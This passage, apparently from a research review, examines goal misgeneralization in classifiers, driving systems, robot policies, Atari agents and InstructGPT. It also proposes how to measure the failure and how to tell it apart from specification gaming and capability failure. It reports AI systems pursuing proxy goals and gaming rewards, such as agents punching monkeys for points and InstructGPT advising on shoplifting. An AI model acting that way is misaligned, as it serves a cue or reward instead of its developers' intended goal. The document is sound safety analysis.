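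Even by this undemanding standard, two of the three goals fit badly. A classifier that only detected the hospital would have no basis for ranking images from the same hospital, so it would score about 0.5 on them. The one trained on both sources scored 0.805 within Mount Sinai. It evidently used signs of disease as well as signs of origin, so "detect hospital" describes only part of what it did. A ruler in the image made the skin-lesion system more likely to call a lesion malignant, but this doesn't show that the system looked only for rulers. The snow classifier fits its assigned goal best, and it is the only one of the three whose correlation was planted.

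A classifier also has few chances to show that it is pursuing a goal. The partner-following agent climbed over bumpy ground and jumped over obstacles to stay on the wrong route, and this persistence makes it useful to describe the agent as trying to follow. A classifier gives one answer per image and has no obstacles to overcome, so "it uses the wrong feature" explains its behavior as well as a wrong goal would. The medical cases therefore provide little evidence about how a capable system would act on a wrong goal.

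### Cars that stay stopped

Systems that act in the physical world are better candidates for having goals, and many of them learn from recordings of people. In behavior cloning, developers train a system to reproduce the action a human took in each recorded situation. *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving* (Codevilla, 2019) tested this method on a new driving benchmark. The method produced complex maneuvers, even in unfamiliar environments, but was limited by biased data and the lack of a causal model.

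One of the best-known failures of such systems is the inertia problem. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) describes how a driving system that receives the car's speed as an input learns that a stopped car stays stopped. In an invented example, a driver waits 30 seconds at a red light, and the recording contains ten decisions per second. The driver stays still in 299 of these 300 decisions and pulls away in one. A system that stays still whenever its speed is zero matches 99.7 percent of the decisions without using the color of the light.

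In the inertia problem, the correlation is inherited from the training data and slightly imperfect. Nobody has to arrange a situation where it fails, because the car meets one every time a light turns green. In these respects the problem is more natural than any of the standard demonstrations. But it's a weak example of a goal, because a car that sits at a green light shows little competence, and most observers would call this a capability failure.

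Researchers also disagree about the cause of such failures. The usual explanation is causal confusion, in which a system relies on something that accompanies the right action but does not cause it. In the related copycat problem, a system that sees its own recent history learns to repeat its last action. Some researchers instead blame feedback, in which the system's own actions take it into situations unlike those in the recordings. The 2026 paper calls these failures a "standing hazard" of learning by imitation and reports that each has so far needed either its own fix or a laborious general one, which is to ask an expert for the right action while the system is operating.

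### Robots that do the familiar task

Newer robot systems provide better evidence. Many of them are vision-language-action models, which take camera images and a written instruction and produce movements. The intended goal is to follow the instruction. But if each scene in the training data usually appears with one task, a robot can identify the task from the scene and do well in training without using the instruction much.

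In *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025) examined Open X-Embodiment, a public collection of more than a million recorded robot episodes. In a simulator, they told three systems trained on this collection to put a spoon on a towel, a task from one part of the collection. All three consistently picked up a Coke instead, a task that appears only in another part.

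This case meets the three conditions for goal misgeneralization fairly well. The recorded actions were correct, the robots handled objects competently, and observers can attribute to them the goal "do the task that belongs to this scene". The researchers arranged the mismatch between scene and instruction, but anyone who asks a robot to do something new in a familiar kitchen creates a similar one.

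The correlation arose from the way people assemble such collections. Different teams record their own robots with their own cameras and tasks, and somebody later combines the results. Xing and colleagues model the simplest version, in which two equally large collections have no tasks and no camera views in common. Within each one, tasks and views are independent. They measure the correlation between task and view in the combined data on a scale from 0 to 1, and show that it equals

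4 / (D + 4),

where D is the total variety of tasks and views within the two collections, measured in bits. If each collection has one task and one view, D is 0 and the correlation is perfect. If each has four equally common tasks and four equally common views, each of the four sources of variety contributes 2 bits, so D is 8 and the correlation falls to 4/12, or about 0.33.

More variety within the collections therefore weakens the cue but does not remove it. In the second example, the camera view still reveals with certainty which four of the eight tasks are possible. That changes only if the collections share some tasks or views.

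The researchers checked this with a real robot arm. They trained an existing model further on two tasks, each filmed from its own camera position, and then swapped the positions. The model succeeded in 20 percent of the swapped trials and often did the task it had been trained on from that camera position instead. After they added recordings of a third task filmed from both positions, the model succeeded 75 percent of the time and stopped making this error. In a simulated version, success fell to zero when they increased the number of camera positions from two to ten but gave each task its own position.

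Other teams have found the same reliance on scenes. *LangForce* (2026) reports that a model trained without instructions succeeded in 44.6 percent of attempts at 24 simulated household tasks, compared with 47.8 percent for a model that received them. This shows that an ordinary benchmark can give developers almost no reason to notice if a model ignores its instructions, though it doesn't prove that the second model did so.

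A robot might also do the familiar task because it can't do the other one, which would be a capability failure. Two further results count against this:

- *When Vision Overrides Language* (2026) reports that robot models carried out the familiar task in a scene even when the instruction was different or empty. When the researchers took away the object used in the familiar task, the models became better at following the new instruction. They had evidently been capable of more than they had shown.
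- *Unmasking the Illusion of Embodied Reasoning in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tested the model GR00T-N1.6 on a coffee-making task built for the purpose. It chose correctly 100 percent of the time when the instruction named a position, such as "top", but only 5 percent of the time when it named a color. Guessing would have given 50 percent. A model that merely failed to understand colors should have scored near 50, so 5 percent suggests that it had tied the word "red" to a particular movement.

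*When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026) finds that susceptibility to this problem varies substantially with the vision-language model underlying the robot system. The paper also introduces a training method that pushes models to pay more attention to the instruction, which often eliminated their reliance on visual cues.

### How found cases differ from constructed ones

The word "found" covers very different amounts of arrangement, as the table shows.

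| Case | What was already there | What researchers arranged |
|---|---|---|
| Partner-following agent | A partner that was always right | The misleading partner |
| Pneumonia classifiers | Different pneumonia rates and labels | The pooling of two sources, and the rates in a later experiment |
| Skin-lesion classifier | Rulers in some pictures | Apparently nothing |
| Wolf-and-husky classifier (constructed) | Ordinary animal pictures | Snow in every wolf picture |
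| Stopped cars | Long waits in the recordings | Nothing, since lights turn green anyway |
| Robots trained on large collections | Tasks tied to scenes | Instructions that did not match the scene |

Apart from the partner-following agent, the found cases involve correlations that were less than perfect, and sometimes far less. About two thirds of the Mount Sinai images showed no pneumonia, yet the classifier still used the hospital as a clue. In the maze games, by contrast, agents stopped following the cue once it failed in about one level in ten. The difference probably comes from the kind of decision each system makes. An agent in a maze has to go either to the corner or to the cheese, so it loses a lot of reward if it follows a cue that often fails. A classifier can let a weak cue shift its estimate slightly, which improves its training score as long as the cue carries any information.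 Exceptions in the data therefore protect classifiers much less than the maze results suggest.

Weak cues also make the learned goal harder to describe. In constructed cases, a short phrase such as "go to the corner" is enough because the researchers gave the system a cue that could completely replace the intended goal. A system trained on messier data can use several cues at once and still do part of the intended task, as the pneumonia classifier did. The robots are an exception, perhaps because they have to commit to one task at a time.

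The cause is also harder to prove in these cases. Zech and colleagues acknowledge that they could not fully assess what else differed between the hospitals. After noticing a problem in inherited data, both they and Xing's team had to create a stronger version of the correlation to get firmer evidence that it could produce the failure. Zech's team set the pneumonia rates themselves, and Xing's team paired tasks with camera positions. These experiments show how the failure can happen, but not how much of the original failure had the same cause. Xing and colleagues say they did not identify which correlations the systems trained on the full collection had learned to use.

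## Attempts to measure how often it happens

In 2022, Shah and colleagues proposed a way to estimate how likely goal misgeneralization is. Researchers would vary features after training that had stayed fixed throughout it, and measure what fraction of these changes cause the failure. Nobody seems to have done the full study, but several teams have done parts of it.

The first difficulty is deciding what counts as a feature. Shah and colleagues imagine an AI system that learned to schedule Alice's social life before the COVID-19 pandemic. She usually met her friends in restaurants, so the system might have learned to book restaurants rather than to arrange whatever she prefers, and nobody would notice until a pandemic began. The absence of a pandemic was a fixed feature of its training, but so were the absence of a major world war and the low price of clean water in rich countries, and nobody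 could list every such feature.

The fraction also depends on how finely researchers divide the list of features. Suppose a game always has the same coin position and background color, and an agent goes to the coin's usual place but ignores the background. If researchers count position and color as two features, half the features cause failure. If they count each of 99 alternative background colors separately, the share is 1 percent. Both counts are defensible, so researchers would need to settle the list before testing and publish it with the result.

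In a small enough domain, researchers can test every case. *Combining Pre-Trained Models for Enhanced Feature Representation in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports the scores of two agents in Breakout, a game of knocking out blocks with a ball, for all 25 combinations of five player colors and five block colors. Brown and Young's 276 pairings of maze objects are also a complete set. Both sets of results have a clear denominator, but they cover very narrow populations.

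### Changing Atari games after training

The closest study to Shah's proposal in reinforcement learning is *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, by Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues (2025). They used several algorithms to train agents on 17 unmodified Atari games, then tested them on about 30 modified versions without further training. They modified the games with HackAtari, a tool that changes values in a game's memory while it runs. For example, it can remove the monkeys from Kangaroo or make the opponent in Pong stand still after returning the ball. Many of these changes make a game easier.

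Professional developers designed the games decades ago for people to play, so any misleading correlations in them come from the original design. Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues (2026), in *JAXtari*, call Atari games "inherently free" of experimenter bias for this reason. That fairly describes the training, but researchers still chose the modifications. The tool also limited their choice, because it can only change what a game keeps in memory. It mostly stops things from happening, and it can't move the ladders in Kangaroo.

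For 15 of the games, the researchers also asked people to play the original and a modified version. People did better on the modified version in 13 of the 15. Agents trained with IMPALA, an algorithm that learns from many copies of a game running in parallel, lost more than half their performance in 10. The human results make it unlikely that the modified games were simply harder.

The paper is inconsistent about some of its numbers. The text mentions 30 variations, but a table lists 32. The number of participants is 128 in one place and 134 in another, while according to an appendix, 160 people completed the experiment and 128 remained after exclusions. These discrepancies don't change the overall picture, but they matter to anyone who wants to take rates from the study.

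A more serious problem is that the researchers chose the 15 variations for the human comparison partly because most agents did worse on them. If agents did badly on only 20 of 100 possible variations, a team choosing this way could easily end up with 15 variations and 10 large drops. So we can't infer from "10 of 15" how often an arbitrary change to an Atari game would hurt an agent. Some agents' scores rose on some of the variations in the study.

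A lower score also doesn't show that an agent was pursuing another goal. The agent may have failed because the screen looked unfamiliar, or it may have learned from a reward that was wrong in the first place, as is probably the case in Kangaroo. The game's documentation describes a mother kangaroo trying to reach her captive joey on the top floor. But Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, found that punching monkeys on the bottom floor earns more than climbing to the joey, so agents tend to stay there and punch. Such an agent would presumably lose most of its score if the monkeys disappeared, but the original fault is specification gaming.

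The HackAtari figures therefore mix several kinds of failure. They are good evidence that agents trained on these games depend on details that people don't need, but they don't measure how often goal misgeneralization happens.

### What went wrong in Pong

Pong is the Atari game in which researchers have examined a misleading cue most closely. Two paddles hit a ball back and forth, and a player scores when the ball gets past the opponent. The computer opponent follows the ball up and down with a small delay, so its paddle's height is almost always a good guide to the ball's height.

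The 2024 paper reports a test of how well one height predicts the other. An agent played at random for 100,000 frames, and both heights were recorded every ten frames. The Pearson correlation, which measures how closely two quantities follow a straight line, was 99.6 percent. It may be slightly lower in games against a skilled agent, since the opponent has to miss the ball for the agent to score.

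The researchers were not looking for this cue. They had built agents whose decisions people can read. Such an agent lists the objects on the screen, calculates relations between them (such as distances), and chooses a move with a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions about these relations. The tree for Pong depended on the vertical distance between the two paddles and made little use of the ball, possibly because the ball flickers on the screen, which makes the paddle a more dependable signal.

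They then made the opponent invisible while it continued to play. Agents trained on the ordinary game dropped to about the level of random play, including both the readable agents and conventional ones that learned from screen images. The conventional agents had averaged 16.4 points in the ordinary game, compared with −20.7 for random play. An earlier check using importance maps, which highlight the parts of an image that affect an agent's decision, had not revealed the problem. The maps had marked the ball and both paddles, so the agents seemed to be attending to the right things.

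An agent can win without seeing the opponent. When the researchers removed the opponent from the list of objects that an interpretable agent receives, the agent learned to play well whether or not the opponent was visible. This does not show that the original agents could have done so with a little tuning.

Whether Pong is a case of goal misgeneralization depends on what the agents do when they fail. The 2024 paper describes the agent as pursuing a side-goal that coincided with the real one in training. *Better Decisions through the Right Causal World Model* (Dillies, Blüml and colleagues, 2025) gives a slightly different account, in which the agent uses the opponent's paddle to estimate where the ball is. Such an agent would still be trying to return the ball, but would be looking for it in the wrong place.

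Hiding the opponent can't show whether the agent has misgeneralized its goal, because it removes the cue without giving the agent another goal to pursue. An agent that plays no better than chance isn't visibly competent at any goal, so this looks more like a capability failure. Stopping the opponent is a better test. The opponent's paddle stays visible but no longer moves with the ball, so an agent that follows the paddle should line up with it and let the ball go past. That would fit Shah's definition fairly well. To check, researchers would need to measure both the score and how closely the two paddles line up.

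The scores on this version are mixed. Dillies and colleagues write that agents do worse if the opponent stops moving while the ball travels toward them. In the 2025 HackAtari study, which stopped the opponent rather than hiding it, the IMPALA agents' score fell only from 9 to 6. These agents evidently relied much less on the opponent, even though the game and its 99.6 percent correlation were the same. We can't predict how far a particular agent will rely on a cue just from knowing that the cue is nearly perfect in the training data.

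### Newer results on modified games

Derstroff, Blüml and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing Object-Centric Reinforcement Learning*, show more clearly that the size of the drop depends on the agent. They trained agents on 13 Atari games and tested them on HackAtari's variations. Two agents had the same network design and differed only in how they received the positions of objects. The agent given each object's position on the screen lost 30 percent of its score on the variations, while the agent given each object's position relative to the character it controlled lost 4 percent.

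An agent of the first kind has to learn separately for every height on the screen that a cauldron five pixels to its right is worth collecting, while an agent of the second kind has to learn this only once. A survey that used only one of these designs would have found the same games either rather dangerous or nearly harmless, depending on the design. Any rate from such a survey therefore depends on the combination of games, changes and agents, not on the games alone.

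The measure of loss matters as well. Derstroff and colleagues calculate how much of its performance an agent retains as

retained share = (score in the variation − lowest possible score) / (original score − lowest possible score).

The lowest possible score in Pong is −21. The IMPALA agents' fall from 9 to 6 is a loss of a third if measured from zero, but only 10 percent if measured from −21, because they retained (6 + 21) / (9 + 21) = 90 percent. A statement such as "lost over half its performance" is unclear without the zero point used to calculate the loss.

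JAXtari, the newest of these projects, reimplements more than 45 Atari games in code that researchers can edit directly. This lets them change things that HackAtari could not, such as the positions of Kangaroo's ladders. The JAXtari team trained agents on 15 unmodified games, three times each, and tested them on a more varied set of modifications. Performance rarely improved on the modified games. The team treats the changes in score as a "proxy" for how well the agents generalize, which is reasonable, but they don't distinguish goal misgeneralization from breakdown any better than the earlier scores did.

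Some of the new modifications would not suit Shah's study because they change the intended goal. JAXtari, for example, lets researchers turn bonuses into penalties or punish the agent for punching. An agent that keeps collecting the former bonuses is doing what its training correctly rewarded. A test for goal misgeneralization has to change the situation while keeping the intended goal the same.

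These results also come from a small group of researchers. Kristian Kersting of the Technical University of Darmstadt co-authored the 2024 Pong paper, the HackAtari study and the other three papers, by Dillies, Derstroff and the JAXtari team. The Breakout experiment suggests that other researchers are starting to use the same tools, but independent surveys of a similar size would be valuable.

### Finding cues without guessing them

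In most demonstrations, researchers think of a cue and then test it, which biases the list toward cues that seem likely to work. In Pong, researchers instead found the cue by inspecting the trained agent. Researchers who study image classifiers had already used a similar approach on a much larger scale.

In *Salient ImageNet*, Singla and Feizi (2022) worked with ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs that was for years the standard test of image classifiers. For each visual feature that a trained network had learned to detect, they showed people the images that activated it most strongly and asked whether the feature was part of the object or merely tended to appear with it. Fingers, for example, often appear in pictures of adhesive bandages. They then used the answers to mark these accompanying features in many more images, and found that several popular classifiers relied heavily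 on them.

In *Spurious Features Everywhere*, Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2023) looked for features that could trigger a classification by themselves. For separating situations, they collected ordinary, unedited photographs that contained the accompanying feature without the object, such as a bird feeder without a hummingbird, and checked whether classifiers named the absent object anyway.

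Both surveys cover correlations that nobody planted, across many kinds of object. They are probably the best evidence that misleading cues are common in ordinary training data. As evidence about goals, they have the same weakness as the pneumonia and skin-lesion classifiers. Their cues also aren't a random sample, because the researchers concentrated on features the networks used strongly. But the method would also work in a study of agents, where it would catch cues nobody had thought of.

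### A study that could yield a rate

An adequate study would draw systems at random from a list instead of choosing ones that seem likely to misgeneralize. The list could be every agent in a public collection on a certain date, or every combination of game, training algorithm and random seed within stated limits.

Researchers would also need a list of features that were fixed, or nearly fixed, in each system's training. They could compile it by a rule, such as "every object's color, starting position and speed", and add cues found by inspecting the trained systems. They should report those cues separately, because they were added on the basis that the system relies on them. Abdel Sadek and colleagues found that the failure depends on how rare it is for training levels to separate the feature from the intended goal, so the study should also record how often each feature varied.

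The researchers would change each feature drawn and check that the intended task is still possible. Human players can test this, as they did in the HackAtari study. Researchers can also train a new agent on the changed version, which would show what score is achievable.

The scoring has to separate competent pursuit of another goal from breakdown. Abdel Sadek's method of writing a second reward function for the cue is a good starting point. In Pong, it could reward the agent for keeping its paddle level with the opponent's. Each test would then have two scores:

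| Intended goal | Cue's goal | Classification |
|---|---|---|
| High | Low | The system generalized as intended |
| High | High | The change did not separate the two goals, so the test says nothing |
| Low | High | Probable goal misgeneralization |
| Low | Low | Capability failure, or pursuit of a goal nobody has listed |

The threshold for a "high" score has to account for chance, since an agent wandering at random also picks up some shields in Monster Gridworld. The researchers could compare each system with a random agent and with one whose training did not contain the correlation. They would also briefly tune each system in the third row on the changed version, to check that it was capable of the intended task there. Systems in the last row are the hardest to judge. People who don't know which cue was being tested could watch recordings of them and judge whether the behavior looks purposeful.

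Finally, the researchers would publish every result, including the null results from systems that ignored the cue.

Such a study would need fairly little computing time for Atari agents. The JAXtari team report that an agent can learn from screen images for 100 million steps in under an hour on a single graphics processor, so training 60 agents would take less than 60 hours. The software also gives the position of every object directly, which makes it easy to calculate a score for the cue. Writing the second reward functions and reviewing the unclear cases would probably take much longer than the training.

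A well-run study of this kind would estimate how often systems learn to follow a cue, which is one of the five factors that determine how many cases get documented. It would not estimate how often users encounter a situation that separates the cue from the goal, and a rate measured in Atari agents might not hold for other systems.

### What a study with no cases could rule out

Suppose the researchers draw 60 combinations of system and feature, test them all properly and find no goal misgeneralization. It would be tempting to conclude that the failure hardly ever happens. But if the true rate is *p*, the chance of finding no cases in *n* independent draws is

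(1 − p)ⁿ.

If the true failure rate is 1 percent, a study that tests 60 combinations has about a 55 percent chance (0.99⁶⁰) of finding no failures.

Statisticians usually look for the highest rate that would still leave at least a 5 percent chance of such a result. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

When *p* is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so *p* is approximately 3/n, a shortcut called the rule of three. For 60 draws it gives 3/60, or 5 percent, and the exact answer is 4.9 percent. So 60 draws with no failures are compatible with a failure rate of up to about 5 percent. To lower that limit to 1 percent, the researchers would need about 300 draws with no failures, and to lower it to 0.1 percent, about 3,000.

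The draws have to be independent. A team might save effort by choosing 12 agents and testing five features on each. This also makes 60 tests, but an agent that resists one misleading cue may well resist the others. In the extreme case where all five tests of each agent agree, the study has only 12 independent results, and the limit rises to about 22 percent. Drawing each combination of agent and feature separately from the full list avoids this problem.

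Missed cases also weaken the result. If the scoring method detects only half of the real cases, 60 clean results are compatible with a true rate of nearly 10 percent. The researchers could estimate how many cases they miss by including a few agents known to misgeneralize, such as the original CoinRun agent, without telling the scorers.

Finding a few cases would not give a very precise estimate of the rate either. If 60 draws turned up three cases, the best estimate would be 5 percent, but the 95 percent confidence interval would run from about 1 to 14 percent.

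## What would have to be shown of a deployed system

A survey of randomly drawn Atari agents could estimate how common goal misgeneralization is among them. With a deployed chatbot or robot, though, someone has usually noticed one odd behavior and wants to know whether it is goal misgeneralization. Seven findings, which serve different purposes, would together make a convincing case that it is.

| What has to be shown | What it is needed for |
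|---|---|
| The feedback was correct wherever the system received any | The definition |
| The system could have done the intended thing | The definition |
| Its behavior fits a nameable goal better than noise or habit | The definition |
| The system is in real use | Calling the case natural |
| The correlation arose from ordinary training | Calling the case natural |
| The failure appears in ordinary use, not only in a purpose-built test | Calling the case natural |
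| Retraining with the correlation broken removes the failure | Confidence about the cause |

A case can lack any of the last four and still be goal misgeneralization. Nobody put the CoinRun agent to practical use, for example, and researchers had to move the coin to expose the problem.

### What the definition requires

A failure is goal misgeneralization, rather than specification gaming, only if the training feedback was correct. In an example from Friedl and colleagues, an AI system is trained to judge whether code is correct, using labels that are always right. It could learn to give the correct label or the label a human engineer would give, since both score perfectly in training. If it later approves faulty code that would fool an engineer, it has misgeneralized. But if engineers had sometimes been fooled when labeling the training data, their labels would have rewarded this behavior,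 and the failure would be specification gaming. The system does the same thing in both cases, so someone has to check the training labels to tell which failure occurred.

The system must also have been capable of the intended behavior, or the failure is one of capability. Shah and colleagues test for capability with quick tuning, which can be a better prompt or a small amount of further training. A prompt is the easiest test for a language model. If adding one sentence to the prompt gets a chatbot to decline dangerous requests, it could presumably have declined them before. A long training run would be poor evidence because it might teach the ability instead of revealing it.

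Attributing a goal is harder, and Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) write in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* that no established method exists for doing it reliably. Their experiment shows how a cue can influence a system without becoming its goal. A language model, GPT-OSS-20B, had to reach a target square in a grid, and in some grids it needed a key to open a door on the way. The researchers then removed the door and left the key, which was now useless. The model still picked up the key in 17 percent of runs, and 75 percent of its non-optimal moves went toward the key. But it reached the target in 98.9 percent of runs. An agent whose goal was to collect keys would have picked one up nearly every time, so this model is better described as sometimes distracted by keys than as wanting them.

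Habits can also look like goals. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) draws on psychology's distinction between habits, which run automatically and respond little to the value of their results, and goal-directed behavior, which selects actions by their outcomes. A chatbot that ends every reply with the same question may just have a habit. If it prolongs the conversation in different ways with different users, and changes tactics when one stops working, "prolong the conversation" is a reasonable description of its goal. Shah's definition doesn't mention habits, but it requires near-optimal performance on a non-trivial task, which a fixed habit will rarely achieve.

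### What makes a case natural, and what shows its cause

The next three items affect what we can infer from a failure about other systems, not whether the failure is goal misgeneralization. A failure in a system in real use got past whatever testing its developer does before release, while a research prototype may not have been through such testing. The other two items exclude cases in which researchers planted the correlation or arranged the test, as they did in the standard demonstrations. A determined tester with a million prompts can probably find some on which any chatbot fails, even if no customer would ever write them.

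Retraining provides the most direct evidence of the cause, but its value as evidence depends on how the developer does it. Further training on examples of the desired behavior can suppress a fault whatever caused it. Mishra and colleagues reversed the shift in their always-A models by training them further without the position bias, though the effect was uneven across models. They relate the result to studies in which small amounts of clean fine-tuning undid much of a model's misalignment. If many kinds of fault are this easy to reduce, a successful repair is weak evidence of where a particular fault came from.

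A more informative experiment would repeat the original training from the same starting point and with the same instructions to the people giving feedback, changing only the examples so that the cue and the intended goal no longer coincide. If the failure disappears, the correlation was probably the cause. If it persists, the correlation may still be the cause, because the new data might contain too few exceptions, as in the maze games where 1 percent was not enough. Retraining a large model is also very expensive, so it makes sense to treat this experiment as a way to strengthen a case, not as a requirement for one.

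### InstructGPT and the shoplifting question

InstructGPT is the best-known candidate from a commercial product. OpenAI made it by training GPT-3, which had learned to predict internet text, to follow instructions. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) report in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* that when a user asked how to steal from a grocery store without getting caught, InstructGPT gave a paragraph of practical advice. GPT-3 instead continued the prompt with more questions, such as how to get away with murder.

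Shah and colleagues suspect that most of the questions in InstructGPT's training were harmless. If so, the goals "give an informative answer" and "give an informative answer unless it would do harm" would have earned nearly the same reward, and the model could have learned either.

**Real use.** The model meets this condition, with a small qualification. According to OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), InstructGPT models had been in beta for more than a year when they became the default on the company's API, the service through which other businesses use its models. The deployed versions were trained on the same human feedback as those in the paper but by a slightly different method, so the published answer comes from a model closely related to the deployed ones.

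Any correlation between informative and harmless answers seems likely to have come from **ordinary training**, because most of the training prompts came from customers and nobody is known to have planted one. But Ouyang and colleagues do not report how many of the prompts were harmful requests, so we can only guess how strong the correlation was.

The evidence for capability is fairly good but indirect. InstructGPT produced less toxic text than GPT-3 when the prompt asked for respectful output. When told to reply "I have no comment" if unsure of an answer, it tended to avoid confident falsehoods. Neither experiment involved declining to help with a crime, and OpenAI described reliable refusal as an open research problem.

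**A nameable goal.** The shoplifting answer was fluent, relevant and detailed, so it wasn't noise. Shah and colleagues propose that the goal behind it was "be informative". But when the prompt asked for toxic text, which isn't particularly informative, InstructGPT produced much more of it than GPT-3 did. "Do what the user asks" explains both results better. However, that is also very close to what OpenAI was deliberately rewarding, which weakens the case for goal misgeneralization.

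**Ordinary use.** The published example doesn't show the behavior in ordinary use, because the developers picked the prompt to illustrate how the model handles harmful requests, although the answer was a random sample. Real customers may well have asked similar questions, but one chosen prompt cannot show how often they did.

No published experiment repeats InstructGPT's training with a larger number of harmful questions and the same instructions to labelers. A later model that refuses to answer such questions would not substitute for that experiment if OpenAI had also changed the instructions.

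That leaves correct feedback, on which the classification mainly depends.

### Would the labelers have preferred a refusal?

About 40 contractors wrote sample answers for InstructGPT and ranked the model's outputs. OpenAI told them to put helpfulness to the user first during training, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation, because this was "what we really care about". OpenAI therefore knowingly trained the model by a different standard from the one it ultimately wanted to meet.

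The usual way to classify InstructGPT's shoplifting advice is to imagine that the model had politely declined to answer during training. If the labelers would have preferred the refusal to the advice, the model misgeneralized from correct feedback. If they would have preferred the advice, the feedback was wrong and this is specification gaming.

The instruction to put helpfulness first suggests that the labelers would have preferred the advice, but OpenAI had chosen them partly for their ability to spot harmful outputs. One of InstructGPT's authors told Shah's team, as a guess, that the ratings of such answers were quite noisy.

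The way the model learned from rankings makes it clearer why this guess doesn't help much. OpenAI trained a second model, the reward model, to give each answer a score *r* that reflects the labelers' preferences. For each pair of answers, its training minimized

−log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−x).

Suppose that labelers compared a refusal with shoplifting advice many times and preferred the refusal in a share *q* of the comparisons. If the reward model can fit these data freely, the average loss is lowest when

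r(refusal) − r(advice) = ln(q / (1 − q)).

The refusal scores about 0.41 higher than the advice if 60 percent prefer it, and about 0.41 lower if 40 percent do. Disagreement makes the difference smaller, but the majority still determines which answer earns more reward. "Noisy" means that *q* was not close to 0 or 1. To classify the case, we need to know whether *q* was above or below one half.

The labelers' overall agreement rate of about 73 percent does not help either, because it covers all kinds of prompts. To save money, OpenAI collected only one labeler's judgment for most comparisons, so even the full records might contain few repeated ratings of the same harmful answer.

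A deeper problem is that the thought experiment doesn't specify which instructions the imaginary labelers are following. They would probably have preferred a refusal under the instructions for the final evaluation, but they might not have under those for training. And if the training data contained no questions about crime, no rating of an answer to one could have influenced the model. All the feedback given would then have been correct, even if the same labelers would have rewarded shoplifting advice if asked. This would be goal misgeneralization under a strict reading of the definition, but specification gaming according to the thought experiment.

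*Outer vs inner misalignment*, an essay on classifying such failures, suggests avoiding imaginary ratings by asking whether the behavior was caused mainly by incorrect rewards in training or by the way the system generalized from them. This question is better because only rewards that the system received could have shaped its behavior. Answering it for InstructGPT still requires the training records. Ouyang and colleagues attribute the model's tendency to answer harmful requests to the priority given to helpfulness in the training data. They also write that they "allow" the model to produce harmful outputs when users request them. Both statements support classifying the behavior as specification gaming, though neither shows how labelers rated any particular answer.

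In *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022) present InstructGPT's answers about crime as a larger-scale example of goal misgeneralization rather than of a wrong reward. They call the example speculative and attribute the conjecture to Shah and colleagues, so theirs is not an independent diagnosis. They also say the developers did not intend the model to answer these questions, which is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's decision to allow such answers. Their discussion of the example omits the instructions to labelers, which are the main reason for doubt.

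Two lesser faults of InstructGPT have different suspected causes. The model often hedged when a simple answer was available, and Ouyang and colleagues suspect that this was partly because they had told labelers to reward humility. If so, the hedging would be specification gaming. The model also sometimes accepted false premises. When a user asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it offered several theories. The researchers suspect that this happened because few training prompts had false premises, so the model had little chance to learn how to handle them. This explanation fits goal misgeneralization better than anything known about the shoplifting answer, although nobody seems to have tested whether the model was pursuing a goal such as "answer the question as asked".

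### Why outsiders can rarely apply the standard

OpenAI published an unusually detailed account of InstructGPT's training, and its authors answered questions about it, but the case is still unclear. Outsiders have even less information about most commercial models, because they can't see the training data or ratings.

Even complete data would be difficult to interpret, because a model like InstructGPT learns in several stages. OpenAI used about 13,000 prompts for training on sample answers, 33,000 for training the reward model and 31,000 for reinforcement learning. In the last stage, all the scores came from the reward model, with no feedback from people.

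A learned reward model can blur the line between goal misgeneralization and specification gaming. Suppose labelers ranked every answer correctly but saw no questions about crime. The reward model might learn that detailed answers are good and then give high scores to detailed advice on committing crimes. The labelers' feedback was correct, so the reward model has generalized badly. But the chatbot trained on its scores received wrong feedback and did what earned the most reward. The same failure is misgeneralization if we count the labelers' rankings as the feedback, and specification gaming if we count the reward model's scores. An investigator has to say which feedback the verdict is based on.

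InstructGPT's reward model was fallible. In a test with separate groups of labelers, reward models predicted the preferences of labelers whose data they were trained on with 72.4 percent accuracy, and those of other labelers with 69.6 percent. Part of the shortfall from perfect accuracy reflects disagreement among the labelers rather than model error.

Behavior can also come from pretraining, when a language model first learns to predict huge amounts of text. OpenAI estimated that InstructGPT's later training used less than 2 percent of the computing power and data of its pretraining, and described this later training as unlocking abilities that GPT-3 already had. If a model gives advice on committing crimes because it is imitating the plentiful examples in internet text, the later feedback may have taught it nothing misleading and only failed to remove the behavior.

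Comparing the finished model with its pretrained version can help. GPT-3's reply to the shoplifting question contained no advice, which suggests that the later training at least made the model more inclined to answer. But this was a single sample, and the two models had different randomness settings. OpenAI also mixed some pretraining text into the reinforcement learning to preserve other skills, and Ouyang and colleagues warn that this may make some undesirable behaviors more likely. Outsiders without access to the pretrained version cannot make even this rough comparison.

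### Too strict or too loose

One objection to the standard is that no deployed system could meet it. If so, we could infer nothing about how often the failure happens from the absence of established cases, and a company could dismiss every concern by withholding its records.

The first point is correct, and anyone who reports that no deployed system has met the full standard should acknowledge it. But the standard is possible to meet. Developers have the training data and could rerun a stage of training on a smaller model. Outsiders can do the same when the data and model are public. Xing's team came close to this with robots. It could inspect a public collection of recordings, and it showed on a real robot arm that breaking the link between task and camera position largely removed the failure. A withheld record should count as missing, not as evidence that the feedback was wrong.

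A more philosophical version of the objection concerns the nameable goal. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. A mouse that runs through a maze toward cheese might want that piece, any cheese, protein or an end to its hunger, and its path fits all four. They conclude that measurements of goal-directedness only indicate how well a formal model fits the system.

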